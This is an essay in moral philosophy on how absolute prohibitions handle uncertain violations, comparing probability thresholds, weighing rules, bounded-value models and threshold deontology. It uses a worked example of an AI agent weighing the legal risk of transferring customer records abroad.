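# Whether probability thresholds turn absolute prohibitions into heavily weighted considerations

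## Absolute prohibitions and the problem of uncertain violations

An absolute prohibition forbids a kind of act however much good the act would do. Familiar candidates are the rules against torture, punishing the innocent and, for Immanuel Kant, breaking a promise. Philosophers who accept at least one such rule are called absolutists. Their opponents include consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and moderate deontologists, who accept rules against killing or lying but think a large enough benefit can justify breaking them.

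Absolutists usually state their rules for cases in which everyone knows the facts, but in practice people seldom do. A judge cannot be certain that the defendant committed the crime, and a driver cannot be certain of reaching the airport without killing someone. An absolutist must therefore explain what to do when an act might violate a prohibition. This is hard to do without giving up what made the prohibition absolute.

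### Prohibitions and weights

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe is a standard modern example of an absolutist. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, she protested against Oxford University's decision to honour President Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She wrote that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends "is always murder". Her rule has no exception for acts that save lives, so it condemns the bombings even if they shortened the war and saved more lives than they took.

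Not all of Anscombe's rules work like this. In her essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), she allowed that taking someone's property without permission is typically unjust, but that blowing up a man's machine may be just if it would divert a flood or stop a fire. Procuring the execution of a man one knows to be innocent would be unjust even if it prevented such a disaster. In a passage reproduced in the de Nicola Center for Ethics and Culture's *Elizabeth Anscombe*, she declined to argue with anyone who thinks, in advance, that it is an open question whether such an execution should be "quite excluded from consideration".

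Anscombe treats the machine owner's claim as a consideration to be weighed. If it has a weight of 50, in whatever unit measures benefits, then destroying the machine is permissible when it does at least 50 units of good. A weight of 50 million would make the rule very strict, but it would still be the same kind of rule, because a large enough benefit would permit destroying the machine. No finite weight can represent the rule about the innocent man, because no benefit is large enough to override it.

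Robert Nozick supplied the vocabulary that much of the later debate uses. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defended a minimal state and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, made respect for individual rights the key standard for judging what states do. Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit how an agent may pursue any goal, rather than as goals themselves. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town, and the authorities could calm it by punishing a man they know to be innocent. Someone who aims to minimize rights violations ought to punish him, because the mob will otherwise violate many more rights. Nozick called that outlook a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. Under a side constraint, the authorities must not punish the man, even to prevent worse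 violations by other people. Nozick's reason was that people are separate individuals, each with only one life, and there is no larger social being who suffers the loss and then enjoys the gain.

An absolute prohibition is a side constraint that no benefit can lift, but not all side constraints are absolute. Nozick himself imagined a tool lent on a condition that the borrower may break only if the gain exceeds a specified amount. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), the philosopher Michael Huemer reads Nozick as an absolutist about rights but points to a footnote in which Nozick nearly retracts that absolutism.

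### Acting without certainty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives examples of several ways to be unsure whether an act violates a prohibition. I might not know whether the act will kill anyone. Perhaps I may kill a wrongful attacker in self-defence but not someone who endangers me through innocent ignorance, and I cannot tell which I am facing. I might have forgotten the details of an old promise. If the rule forbids acting from certain motives, I might be unsure of my own.

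An absolutist might reply that none of this matters to the rule. Either the defendant is innocent or he is not, and the rule forbids punishing him if he is. That is true, but it doesn't help the judge decide what to do. An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, which the encyclopedia discusses, shows why a standard that depends only on the facts cannot be the only one. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. Jill clearly ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would be better for the patient.

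The usual explanation uses expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and the patient's death −100. Drug B is equally likely to cure or kill, so its expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and the same is true of C. Drug A is certain to provide partial relief, so its expected value is 90. These probabilities are relative to Jill's evidence, since one of the two bottles already contains poison and she just doesn't know which.

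Weighed considerations are easy to extend to uncertain cases using expected value. Huemer suggests that if certainly breaking a promise has a weight W against it, then a probability p of breaking it has a weight of p × W. If W is 1,000, an act with a 1% chance of breaking the promise has a weight of 10 against it, and is permissible if it does at least 10 units of good. A weighing rule, in this sense, permits an act when its benefit is at least the probability of a violation times a fixed finite weight.

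An absolute prohibition has no finite W to put into the formula. Using infinity does not help much, because even a billionth of infinity is still infinity. The remotest chance of a violation would then count against an act as heavily as a certain violation, so the absolutist needs some other way to deal with p.

### Three ways to treat a possible violation

Huemer sets out three positions that an absolutist could take on an act with probability p of being a violation.

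- **Zero risk tolerance.** The prohibition binds whenever p is above zero. No benefit can then justify the act.
- **Maximal risk tolerance.** The prohibition binds only when p is exactly 1. In every other case a large enough benefit can justify the act.
- **A risk threshold.** The prohibition binds once p reaches some value t between 0 and 1. Below t, a large enough benefit can justify the act; from t upwards, none can.

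The probability threshold t is the probability of violation at which a prohibition begins to bind. A criminal trial shows how much the three positions differ. Suppose a judge accepts an absolute prohibition on punishing the innocent, and t is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Probability that the defendant is innocent | Zero risk tolerance | Maximal risk tolerance | Threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
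| 0.01% | Must not punish | May punish for a large enough benefit | May punish for a large enough benefit |
| 5% | Must not punish | May punish for a large enough benefit | Must not punish |
| 99% | Must not punish | May punish for a large enough benefit | Must not punish |

Courts could not punish anyone if an absolute rule against punishing the innocent forbade any risk of violation, which seems to be the most faithful reading of such a rule. Witnesses lie and laboratories mix up samples, so no evidence reduces the probability of innocence to zero. Huemer observes that nearly any proposition that could be false has some probability of being false on one's evidence, so almost any act has some chance of belonging to almost any forbidden kind. Promises are the worst case. Whatever I am about to do, there is a tiny chance that I once promised not to do it and have since forgotten. If any chance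 of breaking a promise is enough to forbid an act, then every act is forbidden, even staying in bed, because I may have promised to get up.

Other prohibitions have less extreme results, since someone who sits perfectly still might be certain of killing no one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty calls the demand for such certainty "clearly excessive". This seems right, because it is permissible to drive a friend to the airport even though every such drive carries some risk to pedestrians. An absolutist could still keep zero risk tolerance by confining absolute rules to acts that people can be quite sure they are not performing. Huemer doubts that this works for any widely held theory.

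Maximal risk tolerance has the opposite defect. In the last row of the table, a judge who is 99% sure that the defendant is innocent may still punish him if enough good would come of it. This is the case that the prohibition was supposed to settle. Since almost nothing is completely certain, the prohibition would almost never apply, and Huemer concludes that it would be "impotent and pointless". He adds that even below certainty, an absolutist may require the benefits to be much larger than the harms, so the position does not become ordinary consequentialism. It does become a policy of weighing benefits against harms, perhaps with a strong bias towards one side, in every case that a judge will ever meet.

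Huemer finds this difficulty wherever someone ranks one thing above any amount of another, not only in prohibitions. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, is a change for the worse even if it brings a great net benefit to the people concerned. A donor who shares this view might have to choose between an art school and a charity that would improve many barely tolerable lives. If any chance of a new masterpiece takes priority, all charitable money should go to art, because paying one more person to paint always has some chance of producing one. If only a guaranteed masterpiece takes priority, the art school never does, because nobody can guarantee a masterpiece.

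Most defenders of absolute prohibitions who want a usable rule therefore adopt a threshold. The encyclopedia calls this a "natural suggestion" and gives the example of a rule that permits an act only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below 0.1%. Different prohibitions could have different thresholds. The idea also fits the practice of courts, which convict on strong evidence without requiring certainty.

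Some absolutists might not welcome the comparison with courts. Suppose a court system convicts 1,000 people, each with a 0.5% chance of being innocent. On average it will punish five innocent people, and those who run it can know this in advance. Huemer argues that if knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong, then setting up a system that one knows will punish several seems equally wrong.

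Anscombe could answer with her own remark that killing the innocent "is not necessarily murder", even when one knows "as a matter of statistical certainty" that one's actions involve it. Her prohibition concerned what a person chooses, and the officials of a careful court do not choose to punish anyone they know to be innocent. But she immediately added that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities" does turn such killing into murder. This seems right, but it raises the original problem again. Since a court would be unscrupulous if it convicted on a coin toss but not if it convicted only on overwhelming evidence, there is some degree of doubt between the two at which going ahead becomes unscrupulous. An official who wants to obey the prohibition has to form some view of where it is.

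### Law-following AI

The same problem arises for people who want to build prohibitions into machines. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., *Fordham Law Review*, 2025) proposes that AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, be designed to obey the law. Such an agent would be loyal to its principals, the people or organisations it works for, but would refuse an illegal action even if a principal ordered it. The proposal applies above all to high-stakes settings such as government, and to the core of constitutional, criminal and basic tort law more than to minor regulations. Agents would read and reason about the law in ordinary language, as a human official would, rather than rely on programmers to translate each statute into code. This makes uncertainty unavoidable. An agent told to copy customer records to a server abroad may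 know the relevant statute and still be unsure whether it covers these records, whether the customers consented, or how a court would read an ambiguous clause. If the agent refuses whenever the probability of illegality is above zero, it will refuse nearly everything, but if it refuses only when illegality is certain, it will refuse almost nothing. Any agent that does useful work will therefore run some legal risk, and the article leaves open how much it may run.

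### The question a threshold raises

An absolute prohibition is meant to keep benefits out of the decision. A probability threshold brings them back, at least for every act whose probability of violation is below t, which includes nearly all ordinary acts. Someone also has to choose t. A threshold of one in a billion would stop most useful activity and a threshold of 90% would permit a great deal of harm, so it is difficult to see how anyone could choose a figure without considering what is gained and lost on either side of it. Critics go further and claim that a prohibition with a probability threshold permits and forbids the same acts as some weighing rule with a large but finite weight. If they are right, the absolutist and the moderate deontologist differ only in how they describe their views. For the critics to be wrong, there must be some act that the threshold forbids however large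 the benefit, but that a weighing rule would allow if the benefit were large enough.

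## The argument that a probability threshold is a weight

Thresholds and weights are easier to compare if each is described by the smallest benefit at which a rule permits an act with a given probability p of violation. If a rule sets this minimum at 2 million euros for a 4% risk, an agent may run that risk only for a task worth at least 2 million euros. If no benefit is large enough, the minimum is infinite. Huemer measures the weight of a moral reason in much the same way, by the quantity of some simple good needed to outweigh it.

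An absolute prohibition must put an infinite price on something, if only on a certain violation.

### Four rules and their prices

In the table, b is the benefit of the act, t is a probability threshold and W is a finite weight.

| Rule | Price of a risk p |
|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | Infinite for every p above 0 |
| Fixed threshold t | Finite below t, infinite from t upwards |
| Stakes-sensitive threshold t(b) | The smallest b for which t(b) is at least p |
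| Weighing rule with weight W | p × W |

A fixed threshold t stays the same however large the benefit. It does not specify how much benefit an act needs when its risk is below t. In the simplest version, the act needs no benefit to offset such a risk, so the agent ignores it. In a stricter version, the agent requires a benefit of p × W to offset a risk p below t, and refuses any act whose risk is t or higher.

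A stakes-sensitive threshold rises as the benefit grows. Suppose a company lets its AI agent run a 1% risk of breaking the law for a task worth 500,000 euros, a 2% risk for 1 million and a 10% risk for 5 million. The threshold is always the benefit divided by 50 million euros, so the agent may act when p ≤ b / 50 million. Multiplying both sides by 50 million gives p × 50 million ≤ b, which is the weighing rule with a weight of 50 million euros. For any weight W, an agent that may run risks up to and including b / W may perform exactly the acts that the weighing rule permits. Philosophers call two such rules extensionally equivalent, meaning that they permit the same acts in every case, even if the reasons differ. At a benefit of 50 million euros the threshold reaches 100%, and the agent may knowingly break the law. The collapse argument therefore succeeds against an absolutist who lets the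 threshold rise in this way.

Not every rising threshold is a weighing rule. If the threshold is the square root of b / W, the benefit needed to justify a risk p is p² × W, so with the same W a 10% risk requires a benefit of 500,000 euros instead of 5 million. This does not help the absolutist, because a benefit of W is still enough to justify a certain violation. An absolutist could, however, accept a threshold that rises but levels off. If it gets ever closer to 10% as the benefit grows but never reaches it, a large enough benefit can justify any risk below 10%, but no benefit can justify a risk of 10% or more.

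### The steps from a threshold to a weight

Critics have challenged absolutism over its handling of risk for decades. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) traces the criticism from Nozick through Dennis McKerlie, Shelly Kagan, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith to Huemer. Critics usually conclude that absolutist theories cannot guide people through uncertain cases and that we should give them up. Huemer, for example, recommends replacing them with a weighing rule, and points out that someone who adopts it can still hold that only extreme circumstances outweigh justice or individual rights. According to the bolder collapse argument, an absolutist who adopts a threshold has already adopted a weighing rule. The strongest form of the argument runs as follows.

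1. A usable prohibition needs a threshold t above 0 and below 1, and for each risk below t some finite benefit is enough to justify it.
2. If some benefit justifies a small risk, then some larger benefit justifies any larger risk, up to and including a certain violation.
3. Therefore every risk has a finite price.
4. The price of a risk is proportional to its probability, so a risk ten times as large has ten times the price.
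5. Therefore the price of a risk p is p × W, where W is the price of a certain violation. This is a weighing rule.

Intuitively, larger benefits justify larger risks. Barrington (2022) defends a form of absolutism in *Deontological decision theory* but admits that it is hard to imagine how some amount of good could justify a small risk while no greater amount could justify a larger one. With a fixed threshold of 5%, a benefit of 10 million euros might justify a risk of 4.99%, but 10 trillion would not justify a risk of 5%. This jump violates continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's informal statement of the axiom, an option that is impermissible to choose should remain impermissible if the probabilities change very slightly.

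Absolutists can reject continuity. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, doubts that every acceptable theory of value must satisfy it, since many people would say that we should never risk a severe outcome for a minor benefit, whatever the probabilities. But this defence suits someone who refuses every risk better than someone who accepts a 4.99% risk and refuses a 5% risk.

The case for proportional prices rests on an argument about lotteries. Suppose an agent could perform a task worth 5 million euros that has a 10% chance of being illegal. It rolls a ten-sided die and plans to perform the task only if the die shows a 1. Before the roll, the plan has a 1% chance of leading to an illegal act and an expected benefit of 500,000 euros. Adopting the plan seems permissible if performing the task after rolling a 1 is permissible, and inexcusable if it isn't. So the price of a 1% risk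 should be a tenth of the price of a 10% risk.

Under a fixed threshold that ignores risks below 5%, the agent is permitted to adopt the plan but forbidden to carry it out when the 1 comes up. This looks incoherent, but it also suggests that the agent isn't following a weighing rule. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that absolutists who round small expected violations down to zero break a related axiom, the sure-thing principle, and so cannot be represented as maximising expected value.

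### A cut-off that falls as the harm grows

Nozick considered multiplying probabilities by harms, which might seem to support the critics. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he conceded that risky actions "pose serious problems for a natural-rights position", and asked how small a probability of harm is enough to violate someone's rights. He suggested that the cut-off might be lower for more severe harms. An act would violate a person's rights if its expected harm to that person were at least V, a value that is the same for all acts. If V is 10 units of harm, the cut-off is 10% for a harm of 100 units and 0.1% for a harm of 10,000.

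Nozick's calculation is only part of a weighing rule, because it compares the expected harm with a constant rather than with the benefit of the act. For a harm of a given size, it therefore sets a fixed probability threshold, and no benefit can justify a risk above it. An absolutist can thus calculate expected harms without weighing them against benefits.

Nozick did not adopt the rule, because he saw no acceptable value for V. One candidate is the harm done by the most trivial act that certainly violates someone's rights. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so V could be no more than a penny's worth of harm. If a death is as bad as the loss of 10 million dollars, the cut-off for a risk of death would be one in a billion. Some in the tradition think that even stealing a pin violates rights, which would make the cut-off lower still.

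Benefits do matter in another of Nozick's examples. A society might allow mining and railways because it considers them valuable enough, but forbid compulsory Russian roulette as not valuable enough, even if the roulette has one bullet and so many chambers that it is no riskier than mining and railways are to passers-by. The risk this society permits depends on the benefits, so its threshold is stakes-sensitive. Nozick's difficulty was that people in a state of nature, who live without a government, have no central body able or entitled to make such decisions.

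Nozick also suspected that asking for a cut-off was the wrong way to begin, because any line drawn on a continuous scale of probabilities, other than at 0 or 1, is likely to look arbitrary. A theory that started from something other than this scale might do better, but he knew of no satisfactory one. McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thought he could answer Nozick's argument, but a different argument convinced him that a view based on rights cannot deal with risk satisfactorily.

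The critics get some support from the threat of arbitrariness, since the obvious way to defend a particular t is to weigh benefits against violations. However, weighing them once to choose t is different from weighing them again in every case. A legislature that sets a speed limit considers how much people gain from arriving early, but the limit does not rise for a driver who is late for an important meeting. The collapse argument requires the threshold to change with the benefit in each case, and a threshold chosen by weighing benefits against violations can still stay fixed across cases.

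### Benefits with a ceiling

A rule with finite weight can still forbid some risks whatever the benefit, provided that the value of benefits has an upper limit. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can answer their critics using orthodox expected utility theory, and Black (2020), in *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk*, offers a model of the same type. In these models, each additional life saved adds less value than the one before, and the total never exceeds a finite amount B. A violation has disvalue W, which is larger than B. An act with probability p of violating the rule has an expected disvalue of p × W. Its benefit cannot exceed B, so no benefit can justify the act if p is greater than B / W.

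The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a ceiling of 100 on the value of saving lives and a value of −1,000 for killing an innocent person. No number of lives then justifies more than a 10% risk of killing. Suppose, for example, that saving n lives is worth 100 × n / (n + 9). The formula is arbitrary, but it gives the first life a value of 10 and never quite reaches 100.

| Lives saved | Value | Highest permissible risk of killing |
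|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 9 | 50 | 5% |
| 91 | 91 | 9.1% |
| 991 | 99.1 | 9.91% |

This is a stakes-sensitive threshold that levels off, and both sides can cite it in their favor. A critic can say that killing has a finite negative value and that the agent only multiplies and compares. An absolutist can reply that saving any number of lives would not justify a 10% risk. They disagree because the critic measures benefits in units of value and the absolutist measures them in lives. Justifying a 10% risk takes a benefit of 100 units, which no act can quite reach, however many lives it saves. Lee-Stronach adds that a moral theory does not determine how it must be represented mathematically, so finding a finite weight in one representation does not show that the absolutist was really weighing all along. It is a separate question whether rules that agree in every verdict differ in any way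 that matters.

The model has some advantages. Barrington tests it on Gary, who has an absolute duty not to kill and needs to drive to work. If killing has a disvalue of 10 million and ordinary benefits are worth at most 1,000, Gary may never run a risk of killing above one in 10,000. He must leave a dangerous car in the garage but may take a well-maintained one. He will avoid a third car that is just as unlikely to crash but would launch the world's nuclear weapons if it did, because killing billions is worse than killing one person. He will also prefer a self-driving car that is even safer. An agent that ignored small risks would treat the last three cars alike.

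Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, consider how to compare risks to an innocent person's life with minor ailments. They find it untenable to treat lives as infinitely more important. They acknowledge that a bound on the value of insignificant things looks more promising, but argue that such bounds cause "myriad problems".

To show one of them, Barrington adapts a case from the same three philosophers. Gary's values now include saving lives. A dollar is worth 1 unit, saving one life is worth 1 million, and saving any number of lives is worth at most 5 million. Gary is the president of a charity and is about to drive to work, where he will approve a plan that saves 5 million people. He can take his usual car or, for one dollar more, a car that removes enough carbon from the atmosphere to save one additional life on the trip. The first of the 5 million lives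 is worth 1 million units. The remaining 4,999,999 are together worth at most 4 million, so they average at most about 0.8 each, and the additional life is worth less than that. By these values, Gary should keep the dollar and let the person die.

A defender could say that Gary should consider only what differs between the two cars. The 5 million lives then cancel out, and he is choosing between one life and one dollar. This gives the right answer, but it makes the value of a life depend on which other options are available. This departs from orthodox expected utility theory, in which each outcome has one utility whatever it is compared with. The model was attractive because absolutists could use the orthodox theory unchanged.

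Martin Smith's simpler objection is that a ceiling places different values on different people's wellbeing. In his illustration, a death has a disvalue of 2. The first person's headache adds 1 unit of disvalue, the second person's adds a half, the third person's adds a quarter, and so on, so no number of headaches adds up to a death. The third headache counts for less than the first even though it is just as painful.

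Ceilings also distort choices between uncertain benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions extreme risk aversion near the ceiling, which the formula in the table illustrates. Saving 991 people for certain is worth 99.1. A 99% chance of saving a million people is worth 0.99 × 99.999, or about 99.0, so an agent using the formula would save the 991. Suppose a lottery will select the 991 from the same million people. Each person then has roughly a 0.1% chance of rescue under the option the agent chooses and a 99% chance under the other. Because the agent's choice gives everyone a worse prospect, it violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires choosing an option that gives everyone a better prospect.

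These results are hard to accept in a general theory of morality. Absolutists who adopt a ceiling to make their view mathematically respectable may give up beliefs that are more plausible than the one they were protecting.

### Sending customer records abroad

The collapse argument can look conclusive in ordinary cases but fail in unusual ones. For example, an AI agent might be able to copy customer records to a server abroad but be unsure whether the transfer is legal. One version of the agent follows a weighing rule with W set at 50 million euros. Another has a fixed threshold of 5% and weighs smaller risks at the same rate as the first.

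| Probability that the transfer is illegal | Price under the weighing rule | Price under the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 million euros | 0.5 million euros |
| 4% | 2 million euros | 2 million euros |
| 6% | 3 million euros | Infinite |
| 20% | 10 million euros | Infinite |
| 100% | 50 million euros | Infinite |

Suppose that none of the company's tasks is worth more than 2.5 million euros. Both agents then refuse every transfer with a risk above 5%. The weighing agent would accept a 6% risk for a task worth 3 million euros, and the other agent would not accept it for any task, but the company has no task worth that much. The agents disagree only if the risk is exactly 5% and the task is worth exactly 2.5 million, because the weighing rule just permits that transfer. A manager who reviewed several years of their decisions could not tell which agent was which. This is the ceiling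 model again, with a B of 2.5 million and a W of 50 million.

Even here, the match depends on the second agent weighing risks below its fixed threshold. If it ignored risks below 5% instead, it would accept a 4% risk for a task worth 100 euros, while the weighing agent would require 2 million. The collapse argument therefore applies to a threshold added to a weighing rule, which already contains a weight, but not to the simplest kind of threshold, even when benefits are limited.

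Now suppose a task is worth 10 million euros. The weighing agent will accept any risk up to 20%, since 20% of 50 million is 10 million. If a client offers 50 million, it will make the transfer even when it is certain that the transfer is illegal. The agent with the fixed threshold still refuses any risk of 5% or more in both cases.

Raising W to 200 million euros restores the 5% limit for the 10 million euro task, but it also raises the penalty for a 1% risk from 500,000 euros to 2 million. The agent will now turn down a task worth 1 million euros with a 1% risk, which it used to accept, and it will still accept a risk above 5% for a task worth 11 million euros. To hold the limit at 5% for tasks worth up to a billion euros, W must be 20 billion euros. That makes the agent almost useless for small tasks, because even a risk of one in a thousand then carries a penalty of 20 million euros.

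The critic could instead cap how much the agent values money, so that 10 million euros is hardly better than 2.5 million. This would keep the weighing agent near its old limit, but near the cap the agent would make strange choices about money, for the same reasons that Gary made a strange choice about lives. Or the critic could point out that real companies have finite budgets. That is true, and if a company's tasks never exceed 2.5 million euros, the choice between the two agents may make no practical difference. But this depends on the company's customers, not on the rule, and one unusually rich customer is enough to make the agents act differently.

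### Finite and infinite weights

The example generalises to any fixed threshold t and any finite weight W. If an act's risk is exactly t and its benefit is greater than t × W, the weighing rule permits it and the fixed threshold forbids it. If benefits have no upper limit, such an act is always possible, so no finite weight gives the same verdicts as a fixed threshold. Defenders of fixed thresholds deny the moral claim that a large enough benefit should justify any risk. That claim may be a good reason to give up fixed thresholds, but it cannot show that they are weights.

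If critics try to save the equivalence with a single infinite weight, they get the wrong rule, because that weight treats all risks alike. Martin Smith gives the example of a doctor choosing between three drugs for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but their risks of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. The doctor should obviously prescribe the safest. But if the patient's death has infinite disvalue, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, so the calculation gives the doctor no reason to prefer any of them.

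A weight could reproduce a fixed threshold only if it varied with the probability, staying finite below t and becoming infinite at t. But if weights may vary in this way, every rule that sets the benefit required to justify each risk is a weighing rule, because we can divide that benefit by the risk's probability and call the result a weight. Even zero tolerance would count as weighing. The claim that thresholds are weights would then be true of any prohibition, and so uninformative about thresholds. If the weight must be a single finite number, the claim is informative, but it is false of a fixed threshold whenever benefits can grow without limit.

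## Prohibitions that give way to catastrophe

A fixed probability threshold escapes the collapse argument because it forbids some acts however large the benefit. Many deontologists think no prohibition should do this. In a stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, a hidden nuclear device will kill ten, a thousand or a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. An absolutist must forbid the torture in all three cases. Kant accepted this kind of result, which critics call fanaticism, and wrote that it would be better for the whole people to perish than for injustice to be done.

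Threshold deontology is the usual way to avoid the charge. It holds that prohibitions hold against ordinary benefits but give way when breaking them would avert enough harm. That amount of harm is called the catastrophe threshold. If the threshold for torture is 1,000 lives, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two others, but someone may do so to save 1,000.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended the view in a 1989 article on torture. He set the threshold so high that few if any real decisions by interrogators would reach it. Below the threshold, he expected his view to "operate as absolutely as absolutism in its ban on torturing the innocent" (quoted in Cook 2017, *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*). He compared the threshold to the top of a dam, since water can rise a long way behind a dam without spilling over, and credited the image to Joseph Raz.

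Two cases in Johnson (2019), *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, show the appeal of prohibitions that give way to catastrophe. Leona is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Janik could stop bombs from killing everyone between Washington and Boston, but only by killing a bystander in whose body someone has hidden the detonator. Most people would forbid Leona to kill and would find it hard to forbid Janik. An exceptionless rule against killing the innocent is wrong in Janik's case, and a rule of always saving the most lives is wrong in Leona's.

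Threshold deontologists disagree about how high the threshold should be. Thomas Nagel suggested that the prohibition on killing might give way at about fifty deaths. Most threshold deontologists also think lesser wrongs have lower thresholds, since it should take less to justify punching someone on the nose than killing him. The encyclopedia calls this the sliding-scale version, in which the threshold varies in proportion to the wrong. In the simple version, one threshold applies to every prohibition.

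### Two kinds of threshold

A catastrophe threshold is easy to confuse with a probability threshold, but the two measure different things.

| | Catastrophe threshold | Probability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Harm that the act would avert | Probability that the act is a violation |
| Example | 1,000 lives | 5% |
| The prohibition binds | Below the threshold | At the threshold and above |
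| A certain violation | Permissible if it averts enough harm | Never permissible, if the threshold is fixed |

A rule can have a probability threshold, a catastrophe threshold, or both. The catastrophe threshold matters more for the collapse argument, because it lets the prevention of a large enough finite harm justify even a violation that is certain to occur. An absolutist with a fixed probability threshold of 5% holds that no number of lives saved would justify an act that is certain to kill someone, while Moore accepts that some number would, though it may be very large.

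### A 1% risk of killing

Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only to save at least 1,000 lives. It isn't obvious what this implies for an act with a 1% chance of killing someone. The simplest answer is to multiply the threshold by the probability, as a weighing rule does, so that the act is permissible if it saves at least ten lives. The table compares this answer with two others.

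| Chance of killing someone | Multiplying rule | Full threshold for every risk | Multiplying below 5%, full threshold from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 life | 1,000 lives | 1 life |
| 1% | 10 lives | 1,000 lives | 10 lives |
| 10% | 100 lives | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives |
| 100% | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives |

The sliding-scale version leads naturally to the multiplying rule. If the threshold is proportional to the wrong, killing has a threshold of a thousand lives, and a 1% risk of killing is a hundredth as wrong as killing, then the threshold for the risk is ten lives. This version is also the most open to the objection that it collapses into consequentialism. Citing Amartya Sen, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may be extensionally equivalent to a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does herself.

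The simple version uses the same threshold however serious the wrong is. If imposing a 1% risk of death counts as a violation, the full 1,000 lives must be at stake to justify it. Driving a friend to the airport, which also imposes some risk of death, would then be permissible only in a catastrophe. A defender could reply that small risks are not violations, but that reply adds a probability threshold, as in the last column.

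The rule in the last column is not a weighing rule, because the benefit it requires to justify a risk rises a hundredfold when the risk rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%. But it shares the lottery problem of fixed probability thresholds, since it can permit an agent to adopt a plan and then forbid carrying it out.

Nagel's version does not simply multiply probability by benefit when weighing the case for breaking an absolutist restriction. He thought that case had to be "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". A 1% chance of saving 100,000 people saves 1,000 on average, but because it is far from certain, it would not justify a killing even if saving 1,000 people for certain would.

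The multiplying rule creates a difficulty for Moore's claim that his ban works as absolutely as absolutism below the threshold. If the threshold is a thousand lives when an act is certain to kill someone, the rule lowers it to ten when the chance is 1%, and a house fire can endanger ten people. Suppose a fire crew can save ten people by demolishing an adjoining building that has a 1% chance of containing someone. Under the multiplying rule, the crew should weigh the ten lives against the risk, and the same would be true of one life and a risk of one in a thousand. People almost never reach the threshold when they are certain to kill, but they reach it quite often when they only might. Moore's claim therefore holds for known violations, but it holds for risky acts only if he rejects the multiplying rule.

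### Where the threshold lies

In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Anthony Ellis asks threshold deontologists to say where the threshold is and why. In his example, terrorists will kill some hostages unless you murder someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so some act in the series must be the first right one. Ellis argues that no number can be justified as the threshold over the numbers next to it, and that the difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

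Ellis traces the problem to incommensurability, meaning that the two considerations have no common measure. Murder is supposed to be wrong in itself, while the case for committing it rests on what it would achieve. He contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. People may disagree about how fast is too fast, but they know what they are trying to compare, because the speed limit and the driver's reason for breaking it both concern protecting life and limb.

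Cook replies that the threshold is a range. Between Act 50 and Act 100, say, it might be permissible either to kill or to refrain, and only beyond Act 100 would killing be required. A range fits the way people become unsure in the middle of the series, but it replaces one sharp line with two, at 50 and 100. Cook would locate both by averaging people's considered judgments, separately for each culture, because the theory is meant to capture common-sense morality. An average isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't answer Ellis's question about what makes Act 50 permissible, since a survey can only show that people think it is. Johnson would leave the threshold's location to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, and she doubts that any foundational theory can supply the number.

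*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) offers a different answer, that the most stringent obligation prevails both below and above the threshold. The duty not to kill is more stringent when two lives are at stake, and the duty to rescue is more stringent when a million are. This makes the threshold less foreign to deontology, but a critic will say that comparing the stringency of two duties is weighing them.

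Larry Alexander's best-known objection concerns cases just short of the threshold. If 999 people are in danger and the threshold is 1,000, it seems that an agent could endanger one more person and then save all 1,000 by killing an innocent bystander. A threshold deontologist could refuse to count anyone the agent endangered in order to reach the threshold. That would prevent this, but if a stranger wanders into danger by accident, the bystander still loses his protection because one more person is in danger.

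These objections support the collapse argument less than they seem to. A weighing rule that gives the killing a weight of 1,000 lives also forbids it when it would save 999 people and permits it when it would save 1,000, and somebody has to choose that weight. Anyone who finds the threshold arbitrary should find the weight arbitrary too, unless they give killing no extra weight and count only deaths.

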